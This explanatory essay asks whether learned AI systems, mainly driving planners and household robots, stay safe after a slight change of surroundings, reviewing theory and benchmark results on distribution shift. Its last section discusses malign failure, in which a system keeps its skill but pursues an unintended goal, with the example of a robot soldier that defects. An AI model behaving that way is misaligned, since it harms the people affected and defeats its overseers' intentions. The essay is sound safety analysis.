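# Whether an AI system that works where it was trained is safe in slightly different surroundings

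## The question and the argument for reassurance

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and people often use it somewhere slightly different from where the examples came from. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it meets in use. Suppose a delivery robot has learned to get around one city and has hurt nobody in a year of testing there. Its makers now ship it, with the same software, to a second city, where the pavements, crossings and dogs are slightly different. Will the robot be safe there, and if something does go wrong, how bad is it likely to be?

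For decades, robots gave little reason to ask whether they would be safe in new surroundings. They ran fixed programs inside metal cages, as the Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* recounts, and engineers could work out the limits of the danger by mapping the path of an arm. The machines now moving into hospitals and homes instead follow a policy, a learned rule that turns sensor readings into actions. It is hard to tell from the policy what a machine will do on an unfamiliar street. Driverless cars and software that reads medical scans raise the same problem.

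### What a test score is evidence of

Training works on averages. Engineers collect n situations, pair each situation x with its right response y, and adjust the model f until its average error is small. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write that average as

(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

where the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model's response is. Testing computes the same average over situations that the engineers held back. If those come at random from the same range and mix as the training data (if they are in-distribution, in the jargon), a good score tells the engineers how the robot will do on more of the same. The second city has its own mix and its own average error, which nobody has minimised or measured. To carry the score across, one needs a further assumption. Developers often assume that the data in training, in testing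 and in use all come from one distribution, which Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call the "closed-world assumption".

Safety engineers try to make that assumption hold by limiting where a system may operate. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of places, roads, weather and hours in which it is approved to operate, and no safety guarantee holds outside it. But this domain doesn't match what the model has learned. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign detector for the European market. Chinese signs are outside its domain, while a rare European sign is inside it even though the model may never have learned that sign from the few training images that show it. The model can also fail on a sign with plenty of images, because the training settings that gave the best overall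 score worked poorly for that sign.

Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at Berkeley, argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that much of the harm AI systems do in use comes from shift. Developers presumably did not see the system do bad things in training, or they would not have released it. So if it does bad things afterwards, the likely cause is some difference between the environments of training and use. Plaut admits exceptions. Some faults were there all along, but testers missed them because they were rare or the testing was limited, or found them and accepted them. Several agents can each behave safely and still do harm together, and privacy problems mostly have nothing to do with shift.

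The exception for rare faults greatly weakens the argument when it is applied to driving. Streets have a long tail of situations that are each very rare but together common. A robot can meet one of them for the first time on a corner it has passed for years, without changing cities. The argument also risks being true by definition. Plaut counts the move from "supervised" to "unsupervised" as a shift, and also a jailbreak, which is a prompt crafted to get round a chatbot's safeguards. With a definition that wide, one can trace nearly any new failure to some difference. The argument is stronger when somebody can name the difference before the failure happens, as with a move to a new city.

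### How the second city can differ

Suppose the second city lies further north, and the robot spends its winter afternoons in the dark. Its camera images change, but it should give way to a pedestrian at dusk just as it did at noon. This is an example of covariate shift, in which p(x), the probability of each input, changes while p(y | x), the probability of each right response given the input, stays the same. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime images and then has to fly at night.

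Or suppose that the light is the same but there are more cyclists. The robot has met cyclists before, only less often. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this as sub-population shift, in which both places contain the same kinds of situation in different proportions. Such a shift can raise the robot's error rate even if it handles each kind of situation as well as before. Suppose, using invented figures, that it misjudges one in 50 encounters with cyclists and one in 1,000 with anybody else. Where cyclists make up 2% of encounters, it makes about 1.4 errors per thousand. Where they make up 20%, it makes 4.8, more than three times as many.

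Now suppose that traffic in the second city keeps to the other side of the road. An empty two-lane street may look the same as in the first city, but the correct lane is the opposite one. Here p(y | x) itself has changed, which is called concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of how learning methods cope with different shifts, ranks concept shift as the hardest kind for any model that learns from examples, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the right answers. The model has to learn again, possibly from new labelled examples.

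These categories are hard to separate in practice. Whether a change counts as concept shift depends on what the system takes in. If the robot also receives the name of the country, the empty street at home and the empty street abroad become different inputs, and the change of rule becomes a change of inputs. This helps only if the training data included some country with the other rule. One move can also bring several shifts at once. Hodge and colleagues list a car built for US roads and imported to Britain under covariate shift, because vehicles, weather and road layout all differ, but the rule changes too, since the car has to keep left.

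Engineers also cannot tell from sensor recordings alone which kind of shift they face. A thousand hours of video from the second city will show them how its streets look, but to find out whether the right responses are still the old ones, they would need to know the right responses there, and they don't. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential list of research problems, calls the assumption of pure covariate shift very strong and untestable, and warns that a system built on it could fail silently.

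### What counts as slight

When people say that a second city is only slightly different, they usually mean that it looks slightly different to them. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, told the Future of Life Institute (2016) that speech recognisers trained on unaccented American speakers in quiet rooms did very well on such speech and terribly on accents or background noise. A human listener hardly notices the noise. Sinha and colleagues imagine a household robot that has learned to identify cooking utensils partly by the kitchen behind them, and so fails to recognise a pan on a sofa.

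A change that looks large to people can also be small for a machine. A street looks very different to people after dark, but a laser scanner supplies its own light, so its distance readings stay about the same. The same change can therefore be large for a robot's camera and negligible for the scanner beside it.

One could instead use a statistical measure. Sinha and colleagues point to classic results that relate the loss of performance under a shift to how well a classifier can tell data from the two places apart. By that measure, two cities are close if the classifier does little better than guessing. Measuring the size of a change by the trouble it causes would make "small changes cause small losses" true whatever happened, and therefore useless to anybody deciding whether to ship the robot. Companies and regulators have to judge whether a change is slight before the move, so it is better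 to call a change slight if a careful person would adjust to it within a day or so, which makes even left-hand traffic a slight change.

Some slight changes leave the right action undetermined. Plaut describes a robot that has learned to make coffee on a counter that was always clear. One day there is a vase on the counter. Breaking it might be bad, good or neutral, and all three possibilities fit the training data equally well. Adding vases to the training data would settle this case, but the same problem would arise with the next unforeseen object.

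### Accurate, safe, catastrophic

Accuracy measures how often a system makes errors, while safety depends on how often harm occurs multiplied, as a first approximation, by how severe it is. Two robots that each misjudge one encounter in a thousand are equally accurate, even if one errs by braking for plastic bags and the other by failing to brake for toddlers. Sinha and colleagues add that a model's errors matter only if they affect what the whole machine does. A drone that misses a pedestrian in one camera frame may or may not have safeguards that prevent an accident. They therefore want engineers to judge the competence of the entire robot, in a changed setting and over time, whereas much of machine learning judges the accuracy of a single model.

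Multiplying frequency by severity also has limits. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) divide the uses of AI into low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, and high-stakes settings, where the aim is to avoid the worst case. A pavement robot may spend most of its day in a low-stakes setting and only a few seconds in a high-stakes one.

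"Catastrophic" here means that nobody can repair the harm. Plaut prefers "irreparable" to "irreversible" because some errors, such as smashing a shop window, cannot be undone but can still be made good. A death cannot be made good, so the word needs a scale. When a driverless car kills a pedestrian, the failure is catastrophic for that person but not for the city. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a hypothetical agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives a shortage in one region, which could do irreparable harm to many people at once. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson make a similar distinction for AI that acts physically, separating injuries to individual workers from the large-scale risks of widely deployed robots and drones, and they note that physical actions are often irreversible.

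The scale of a failure also depends on how many copies of the system are in use. If ten thousand vehicles run the same policy, they share its faults, and a failure that is catastrophic for one person can recur across the fleet until somebody notices. The claim that failures after a small change in surroundings are unlikely to be catastrophic may hold for society as a whole but not for a pedestrian on a crossing.

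### The argument

The case for reassurance has several parts, which different people have put forward for different purposes. What follows is a reconstruction:

1. A small change of surroundings causes only a small loss of performance.
2. If the change does confuse the system badly, the system acts too incompetently to do great harm.
3. The system can tell that it is somewhere unfamiliar.
4. It can then stop, or ask a person for help, without doing harm in the process.
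5. Engineers can repair whatever still goes wrong, using new data, before the harm mounts up.

So failures after a small change of surroundings are unlikely to be catastrophic.

The claim about small losses is more often assumed than argued for. Developers fall back on it when they concede that the closed-world assumption does not quite hold. The claim about incompetence has circulated among AI alignment researchers as an informal conjecture that an agent too far from its training to keep to its intended aims will also be too far from it to act intelligently.

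Many people advocate AI systems that recognise the unfamiliar and respond safely, but most of them present this as something still to be built. Taylor et al. (2016) include in their research agenda the question of how to train systems to detect and report cases where the training data leave the answer badly under-determined. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sets a similar goal, that a system should often perform well in new conditions, recognise when it is performing badly, and then act conservatively or ask for human input. Plaut's programme is to have agents notice uncertainty, ask for help and behave cautiously until help arrives. None of them claims that present systems have these abilities, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* observes that a learned system in unfamiliar conditions may do badly while appearing to do well. The argument for reassurance assumes that the robot already has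 abilities that this research only aims to develop.

The argument that people will probably fix problems as they come up has the best-known defenders. In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Bergal (2020) reports conversations with researchers who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI. Rohin Shah gave this argument as his main reason for optimism, and Adam Gleave and Paul Christiano also mentioned it. Shah expects progress to be gradual, so that systems will fail in ways short of human extinction before they fail in ways that cause it, and developers will learn from the smaller failures. Speaking to Robert Wiblin in December 2025, by then as head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, he still expected to see problems coming. He said that developers can quickly update filters that sit outside a deployed model, but that changing the model itself has unforeseen effects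 on everything else it has to do, and that a filter cannot solve every problem.

Bergal contrasts this with her impression of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing and pessimistic AI safety group, who expect that people will have incentives to hack around a failure and redeploy. Shah's Alignment Newsletter identifies the same crux, which is whether the field will solve the problems it meets or apply a "bandaid fix that doesn't scale". All of these people had far more powerful systems in mind than a pavement robot. The robot is in one way the easier case, since its failures will be early, visible and mostly minor. But the optimists were reasoning about the survival of humanity, for which a single death can serve as a warning, and that warning comes too late for the person who dies.

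### Layers of protection, and what can defeat them together

The argument's strength is that it does not depend on any single premise. The *Alignment Newsletter* attributes similar reasoning about AI risk in general to Christiano, who says there are many "saving throws", or ways disaster could be averted, and any one of them is enough. The first four premises seem to work like that for the robot. Its performance mostly holds up. If it doesn't, the robot blunders about harmlessly. If the blundering is not harmless, the robot recognises that it is lost and stops.

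Suppose that each of these four layers fails in one unfamiliar situation out of ten, and that the failures are independent. Recognising and stopping protect only when both work, because a robot that does not notice anything odd has no reason to stop, and one that notices but cannot stop safely is not much safer. Both work in 81% of cases, so this part of the protection fails in 19%. All the protection therefore fails together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.19, or about once in 530. Treating recognising and stopping as separate safeguards would give 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000, which is reassuring but somewhat too optimistic.

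Independence matters far more than this correction. The exact chance that all the layers fail is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has*, and so on for each later layer. If a single cause is behind every failure, each factor after the first is 1, and the layers all fail together once in ten. Now suppose a common cause makes all four layers fail in one situation out of a hundred, and they fail independently the rest of the time, with each layer's overall failure rate still one in ten. All four then fail together about once in a hundred. That is a hundred times the independent rate, although the common cause accounts for only a tenth of each layer's failures.

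Suppose, for example, that it rains a lot in the second city and the robot's vision model does not detect people under umbrellas. The robot's performance drops, but the parts that plan and steer work as well as ever. They receive a picture of an empty pavement, so the robot drives smoothly at full speed. If its check for unfamiliar surroundings uses the same vision model, the check also finds an empty pavement, and the robot neither stops nor calls anyone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that checks of this kind, such as a test of whether the visual system classifies the route as clear, may fail silently and unpredictably when the data differ enough from the training data.

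Repair should not be included in the multiplication, because it starts only after something has gone wrong. It cannot help the first person the robot hits, but it can reduce the number of people hit later. How much it reduces that number depends on how often failures occur while the engineers are still working. During that time, a fleet whose layers fail together once in 10 unfamiliar situations will do a thousand times as much harm as one whose layers fail together once in 10,000.

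## Does a small change of surroundings cause only a small loss of performance?

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a theorem that comes close to supporting the first premise, that small changes cause small losses. The theorem applies to domain adaptation, the branch of machine learning that deals with moving a model from one source of data to another. It gives an upper limit on a learned rule's error in a place its training data did not cover.

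### A ceiling on the error in a new city

In *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), a paper on language processing, the theorem takes this form:

error in the new city ≤ error in the old city + ½d + β.

Each error is the share of situations in which the rule gives a wrong response. Engineers measure the error in the old city when they test the robot there. The quantity d measures how different the two cities are. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that one takes two rules the model could have learned and compares how often they disagree in each city. The quantity d is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of rules can produce. The last term, β, is the old-city error plus the new-city error of the best single rule for both cities together.

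The proof compares the robot's rule with the best shared rule. In the new city, the robot's rule can be wrong only where the shared rule is also wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often there than in the old city, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The ceiling on the robot's error rate in the new city is therefore its error rate in the old city, plus ½d, plus the shared rule's error rates in both cities. To use invented figures, if the robot errs in 1% of situations in the old city, ½d is 3 percentage points, and the best shared rule errs in 0.5% of situations in each city, then the robot will err in at most 1 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5% of situations in the new city.

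Engineers can estimate d from video of both cities alone, because they can see whether two rules disagree without knowing the right response. Estimating β is much harder, because it depends on the right responses in a city where they have none on record. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that even identical distributions of inputs in two places may not be enough for a rule learned in one to work in the other. If no single rule does well in both places, as with the empty street where traffic keeps to the other side, training in the first cannot produce a good rule for the second.

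The theorem supports the reassuring claim if "small" means a small d and a small β, but not if it means a change that merely looks small to people. A large neural network can represent an enormous number of rules, and two of them may agree on nearly every street in Boston while disagreeing on nearly every street in Singapore. Half of d is then close to 1, and the theorem's upper limit on error is so high that the robot could be wrong all the time without exceeding it. That isn't evidence that the robot will always be wrong, but it does mean that only tests can show how large the loss is.

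### Where performance has held up

The best-known evidence for the optimistic view is in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Miller and colleagues tested many image classifiers on fresh data like the training data and on shifted data, such as satellite images from other years and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. When they plotted accuracy on the shifted data against accuracy on the familiar kind, using a suitable scale, the models fell close to a single straight line, even though they differed in design and amount of training. Models that were more accurate on the familiar kind of data were also more accurate on the shifted data, by a predictable amount. The fit was tighter than Ben-David's theory gave reason to expect.

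However, the models can all lie on one straight line and still all lose a lot of accuracy when the surroundings change. The pattern does help engineers choose between models, since the model that scores best where it was trained should also be the best one to use in the new surroundings.

The correlation between accuracy in the training surroundings and accuracy in new ones has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found that it was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue slides from other hospitals. Teney and colleagues (2022) later reported real datasets on which models that were more accurate in the original surroundings were less accurate in the new ones. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) showed that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can cause this reversal. The correlation is common enough to be a reasonable first guess,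 but engineers have to test a system in its new surroundings to find out whether it holds there.

For household robots, the most encouraging result comes from π0.5, a system the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025. It is a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements. The company had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. When the training data covered about a hundred homes, the robots did nearly as well as a comparison model that had trained in the test homes. The company scored progress on the task, so the results give little information about breakages.

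In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a driving planner works in a new city. They built a benchmark called CityTransfer-Bench from nuScenes, a public collection of drives that human drivers recorded in Boston and Singapore. They trained a planner on Singapore alone, tested it on Boston, and compared it with the same planner trained on both cities. The average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took was 1.045 m for the Singapore-only planner and 0.871 m for the planner trained on both cities. The shares of plans that would have hit something were 0.442% and 0.373%, respectively. The Singapore-only planner was about a fifth worse on both measures, but this probably overstates the effect of changing city, because Singapore makes up less than half of nuScenes and that planner therefore also had less training data.

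Perception scores fell much more than planning scores. Qian and colleagues ran the same comparison on a separate detection model, whose precision score was 16.45 when trained on both cities and 10.18 when trained on Singapore alone. A third model, which draws a map of the surroundings from camera images, scored 76.0 with both cities and 43.5 with Singapore alone. It is odd that planning held up so well when perception in related models dropped so sharply.

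One possible reason is that the planner, UniAD, also receives signals about the car's own motion. On a recorded drive, a plan that continues the car's current motion will often be close to what the human driver did. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this explanation in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*. On ordinary images from both cities, UniAD had a path error of 0.94 m and a collision rate of 0.29%. The densest artificial fog in their tests, which would alarm a passenger, raised these only to 1.03 m and 0.32%. They also tested motion blur combined with random errors in the car's heading (half a degree) and position signal (about 20 cm, which a passenger would never notice). Together, these changes raised the path error to 1.62 m and the collision rate to 0.85%.

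The loss was not proportional to the change. The mildest disturbance added 68 cm to the path error. Raising the position error to one metre and the heading error to two degrees added only 6 cm more, but at four metres and ten degrees the path error reached 4.05 m.

### Equal scores at home, unequal scores away

The theorem's d is large when some pair of rules agrees in the training surroundings but disagrees elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) showed that ordinary training produces such pairs. They called the problem underspecification, because the training data and the test score do not determine which of many rules the model will learn. They trained the same model repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random numbers that set its starting point. The copies had almost equal scores on the usual test, but their scores varied more on harder tests that the developers had not trained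 for. For example, copies of a model that looks for eye disease in retinal photographs were about equally accurate on pictures from familiar cameras, but differed in accuracy on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data.

If two copies of a robot's policy score 99% in a test in the first city, the test gives no reason to prefer either. Yet one may have learned to recognise kerbs by their height and the other by the colour of the local stone, in which case they will behave differently in a city with different stone. Knowing that the average loss across copies is small doesn't help much, because the company ships only one of them.

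Driving systems of different designs show a similar spread. Fang and colleagues tested seven planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that runs each planned path in a simple simulation and scores it out of 100 for safety, comfort and progress. The planners all scored between 87.1 and 91.4 on clean images, but between 75.3 and 88.1 under heavy image noise. DriveVLA-W0, which had the lowest clean score, lost one point and came second under noise. LTF started nearly two points ahead of it and finished almost eleven behind. Because these planners differ in architecture and training, this is a broader effect than the one D'Amour and colleagues isolated. The noise was also the harshest of five settings, which few people would call a slight change. Still, nobody could have predicted the spread from the clean scores alone.

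### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The discussion so far treats each decision separately. Mislabeling one photograph doesn't change which photograph a classifier gets next, but a robot that steers slightly wrong ends up somewhere slightly different, so its next camera image is different too. If it learned by copying people, who rarely made that mistake, its training data contain few examples of how to return to the right path.

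Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much loss this can cause. Suppose a policy copies an expert over a task of T steps and makes a mistake with an average probability of ε per step on the expert's own path. Each wrong step adds at most 1 to the loss. If the policy always recovers at once, the expected total loss is at most Tε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.1, or an average of one wrong step in every ten runs.

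If a mistake instead leads the policy into unfamiliar states from which it never recovers, every later step may also be wrong. In the worst case, all of the risk falls on the first step. An average mistake rate of 0.001 over a hundred steps then means a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step, which makes all hundred steps wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals Ross and Bagnell's bound of T²ε. This is a hundred times the number with recovery, although the mistake rate on the expert's path is the same.

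A slight change of surroundings can make the first mistake more likely, and doubling ε doubles both bounds. It can also remove whatever the policy used to recover, such as a painted line at the edge of the road that brought it back to its lane. The worst-case cost can then grow a hundredfold even though the error rate per step, which engineers usually measure, stays the same. The bound describes the worst case, and many real systems recover from most of their mistakes, especially if the training data include corrections, as in the DAgger method, where the expert labels the situations that the learner gets itself into.

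Tests on recorded drives cannot show mistakes compounding, because the camera images come from a car that a person drove. Even after a bad plan, the system receives the next image from that person's path. Showing how mistakes build up requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions determine what happens next. Fang and colleagues ran five driving models on ten simulated closed-loop routes, with and without heavy image noise. On average, the models had collisions on 36% of the routes with clean images and 66% with noisy ones. With only ten routes, a collision on one more route raises a model's rate by ten percentage points.

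### From Boston to Singapore

Fang and colleagues also tested a change of city without any artificial noise. They trained SparseDrive, a model that plans a path from camera images, only on the Boston drives in nuScenes and tested it in three districts of Singapore. The errors and collision rates are averages over plans reaching one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Place | Path error (m) | Plans that would collide (%) |
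|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 0.51 |

The average path error roughly doubles, while the collision rate in Queenstown is 10 times the rate in Boston, and in Holland Village it is 51 times the Boston rate. The loss of performance could seem moderate from path error alone, but the increase in collisions is severe.

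These multiples are uncertain. The Boston rate of 0.01% is rounded and could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the true multiple for Holland Village may be as low as 34 or as high as 100. Fang and colleagues also do not state whether the Boston test scenes were left out of training. If they were included, the Boston collision rate is too low. The public version of SparseDrive, which was trained on both cities, had a collision rate of 0.08% across both on ordinary images, after a light adaptation that hardly changes such scores. Queenstown's rate is only a quarter higher than that, and Holland Village's is about six times as high.

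In absolute terms, the collision rate in Queenstown rose by 0.09 of a percentage point, close to the rise of 0.07 that Qian and colleagues found in the other direction. The Queenstown increase looks much worse in relative terms mainly because it started from 0.01%, while the other started from 0.373%. The rises of 0.44 and 0.50 points in One-North and Holland Village are harder to dismiss, since they mean roughly one extra colliding plan in every 200.

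These plans were tested on recorded drives, so no real crashes occurred. The other road users in the recordings do not react, so some of the planned collisions might not have happened on a real street, where a cyclist could swerve or a driver could brake. But the car also returns to the human driver's path after every bad plan, so its errors cannot build up as they could on a real street. Nobody knows how far these two distortions cancel out.

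The SparseDrive test also lacks a model trained in Singapore, so one cannot tell whether the Singapore districts are unfamiliar or just difficult. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) include such a model in a closed-loop simulator test. They trained one policy to imitate human drivers in Boston and another to imitate drivers in Singapore, using 3,200 short scenarios for each, and tested both in both cities. A policy succeeded if it reached its goal within nine seconds.

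At home, the two policies did equally well. The Boston policy succeeded in 55.8% of Boston scenarios and the Singapore policy in 55.5% of Singapore ones, so neither city seems to be much harder than the other. Away from home, the Boston policy succeeded in 42.3% of scenarios and the Singapore policy in 36.7%. The move therefore cost 14 percentage points in one direction and 19 in the other. That is a substantial loss, but a smaller one than the 42% suggests on its own, since the same policy already failed 44% of the time in the city where it had learned. No company would put a policy like that on the road even at home, and one with far more training data might lose less. (Wang and colleagues' main result concerns a training method that raises the Singapore figure to around 90% by practice on the city's map.)

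Boston drives on the right and Singapore on the left, a slight change for a careful driver, but this difference explained little of the Boston policy's loss in Singapore. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore scenarios so that traffic kept to the right, the policy's success rate rose from 42.3% to 44.0%, recovering less than two of the fourteen points it had lost. Mirroring the Boston scenarios recovered an even smaller share of the Singapore policy's loss. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest to differences in road geometry, junction layout, lane width and traffic density, which a visiting driver would soon get used to.

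Still, a success rate counts a late arrival and a head-on crash as the same failure. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the Singapore policy keeps to the left in Boston and meets an oncoming vehicle after 3.6 seconds. Driving on the wrong side may therefore explain few of the failures but a larger share of the severe ones. Their figures do not show how many collisions the mirror image prevented, so this remains unsettled.

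The two policies differed in their reported causes of failure. In Singapore, the Boston policy collided in 3.9% of scenarios, and most of its failures came from leaving the road or running out of time. In Boston, the Singapore policy collided in 11.2% of scenarios, almost three times as often, although the two policies had similar overall failure rates of 58% and 63%.

### What an average leaves out

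SparseDrive's average path error was almost identical in two Singapore districts, One-North and Queenstown, at 1.06 and 1.08 m, yet it planned more than four times as many collisions in One-North. The average doesn't capture this difference because a plan that strays a metre into an empty lane adds as much to it as one that strays a metre into a cyclist.

Rare large errors also have little effect on an average. Suppose a system makes 1,000 plans, of which 999 are off by half a metre and one is off by five metres. The average error is about 0.50 m. In a new city, ten of the 1,000 plans are off by five metres and the rest are still off by half a metre. The average rises to about 0.55 m, an increase of 8%, although there are ten times as many five-metre errors. An alarm set to go off at a 10% rise in average error would miss the change.

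Fang and colleagues' tests include real cases similar to this one. Under artificial snow, the path error of a model called CoIRL-AD rose only from 0.63 m to 0.64 m, but its collision rate rose from 0.18% to 0.53%. For five of the six models they tested under heavy noise, path error rose by a third to two thirds, and the collision rate became 3 to 4.5 times as high.

They also picked out the scenes in Singapore with the most intense interaction between road users, which make up less than 5% of the test data there. In those scenes, the Boston-trained SparseDrive had a path error of 0.84 m, lower than its average in any of the three districts, but a collision rate of 1.15%, more than twice that of the worst district. Perhaps cars in such scenes move slowly, which leaves less distance for a planned path to go wrong, but also have less room around them. The collision rate is imprecise because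 there are so few scenes. When Fang and colleagues added fog to these scenes, the same model's planned paths had fewer collisions, which is more likely due to chance than to the fog.

Changing a planner's training can lower its average path error but raise its collision rate, so a developer who picks the version with the lower average error may pick the more dangerous one. Qian and colleagues tried several ways of adding synthetic images to the Singapore planner's training. With images from a generator called Panacea, path error in Boston fell from 1.045 to 0.982 m, but collisions rose from 0.442% to 0.555%.

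The error rate in Ben-David's theorem counts a needless stop and a failure to give way equally, so the theorem's guarantee does not extend to severe harm. To extend it, one would have to apply the theorem to severe errors alone, with enough data on them to measure a rate that may be one in a million.

A collision rate measures safety more directly than a path error does, but it also averages over events of very different severity. None of these city tests separates fatal collisions from minor ones, such as a scraped bumper.

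### When a familiar cue is missing

A move to another city changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) changed one thing at a time. They built a hundred pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The two routes in a pair share the same stretch of road and the same traffic. The first contains a kind of situation included in the models' training, such as a construction site with its usual warning sign and cones. The second contains a variation, such as the same site without the sign.

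Seven learned driving models had an average success rate of 63% on the familiar routes and 48% on the altered ones. Gerstenecker and colleagues give the average drop as 22.8%, relative to each model's own success rate on familiar routes. The driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, fell by less than 9% on average. A driving program with hand-written rules went from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the altered routes were not much harder in themselves. The team had extended this program to cover the new situations, and it received exact information from the simulator.

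Some changes did almost no harm. The four best models mostly drove on as they should when the change was irrelevant, such as a construction site beside the road or a crowd standing safely on the pavement. They also coped fairly well when they had to slow down for something that looked unfamiliar, such as an animal stepping into the road instead of a pedestrian, or a stop sign with stickers on it. In these cases their combined score (an average of driving score and success rate) fell by only about 7%. This is decent evidence for the optimists, since the models had learned something more general than the exact look of the objects they were trained on.

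The losses were much larger when the car had to steer around something unfamiliar (34% on average) or behave in a way it had seldom seen (54%). A model called SimLingo collided in 87% of cases when a small group of people walked along the lane ahead, although its combined score on the matching familiar routes had been 98.5 out of 100.

PlanT 2.0 shows that better sensors would not be enough. Its model receives the true position of every object directly from the simulator instead of relying on cameras. It scored 100 at ordinary construction sites, but 0 when the team removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign standing in the road, which a human driver would hardly consider a different situation. The model still had the obstacle's exact position, but it had learned to change lanes when there were cones, a rule that had worked perfectly in training. Another model, TransFuser++,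 seems to have relied on the warning sign, since its score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was removed.

The results in *Fail2Drive* partly fit the pattern that Miller and colleagues found. Success rates on familiar routes were useful for ruling out weak models, but were a poor guide to which of the good ones to trust. The three weakest models on familiar routes were also the three weakest on the altered routes, much as a straight line would predict, but the order at the top changed. PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate on familiar routes, 85%, and fell to 58% on the altered routes, behind TransFuser++. SimLingo, second on familiar routes with 79%, dropped to fourth.

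Gerstenecker and colleagues searched for situations in which the models would fail, so their figures don't estimate performance in an average new town. Some of the changes are large. One set of routes has a wall across the road, usually printed with a full-size photograph of a road, which might well fool a person too. The graphics are also far from realistic, and the researchers don't claim that the results carry over to real streets. But an average can hide such failures when they are rare. Suppose that one encounter in a hundred in a real town resembled the altered routes. A drop from 63% to 48% in those encounters would lower the overall success rate by 0.15 percentage points, which no ordinary road test would detect.

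Robot arms show the same sensitivity. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and recent vision-language-action models complete well over 90% of them. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei and colleagues varied the camera angle, the arm's starting position, the lighting, the background and other details. Under modest changes, success fell from 95% to below 30%, with changes to the camera angle and starting position causing the largest drops. Rewording the instruction had little effect, and further tests showed that the models largely ignored it. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou and colleagues altered objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and reported that success could fall from over 90% to zero. Some models still reached for the usual spot after the experimenters replaced the target with a different object.

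Differences in training data can explain both these collapses and π0.5's success in unfamiliar homes. Researchers usually fine-tune a model on LIBERO's own demonstrations before testing it there, and those demonstrations show a few scenes from fixed camera positions. With such data, a policy can do as well by memorising where to reach as by finding the bowl. The robots in the tidying experiment had learned from about a hundred homes, where memorising would have failed. Moving a camera by a few centimetres is therefore a large change for a policy with narrow training but may be trivial for one with broad training, even if both complete 95% of the standard tasks.

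## Is a confused system too incompetent to do great harm?

In *LIBERO-PRO*, the robot arms that kept reaching for the usual spot failed completely at the task but did little damage. The second premise of the argument for reassurance is that most bad confusion ends this way, because a system that no longer understands its surroundings cannot do anything effective in them.

The idea that a confused system is too incompetent to do great harm assumes that a system far from its training loses its competence along with its aim, and that great harm takes competence. If the first assumption is false, the system can skilfully do the wrong thing. If the second is false, it can do great harm through its mistakes.

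### Christiano's claim and the conjecture

People often trace the first claim to a narrower one that Paul Christiano made in 2018. He divided failures in new situations into benign and malign ones. A system fails benignly when it meets something it cannot handle and performs badly or erratically, and malignly when it keeps behaving competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. He thought malign failures were less likely and hoped engineers could rule them out even in the worst case.

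Christiano based this hope on how training works. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes the numbers inside a network a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces its errors on the training examples. If part of the network does nothing on those examples, gradient descent can't make that part good at anything. So any intelligence the network shows in a new situation must come from parts that were already active in training. Christiano concluded that engineers might find the machinery behind a malign failure by studying the network on its own training data, without imagining every situation it could meet, though he called the whole matter extremely subtle.

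A reader later turned this into the informal "Aligned or Benign Conjecture", which underlies the second premise. It holds that agents trained with a loss function that correctly ranks good and bad behaviour lose their intelligence wherever they lose their aims. The reader found this plausible but thought it might fail when a situation is unfamiliar to the agent as a whole yet entirely familiar to some of its parts. For example, a robot soldier might defect to another army and fight as well as before.

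Christiano replied that he did not believe the conjecture at all. He still held that any working machinery in a network must have been active in training and that it does, in some sense, the same thing afterwards. But it doesn't follow that the machinery is directed at the same goal in new surroundings, or at any goal connected with the loss function, because the loss function only ranked policies by how well they behaved in the situations that came up in training.

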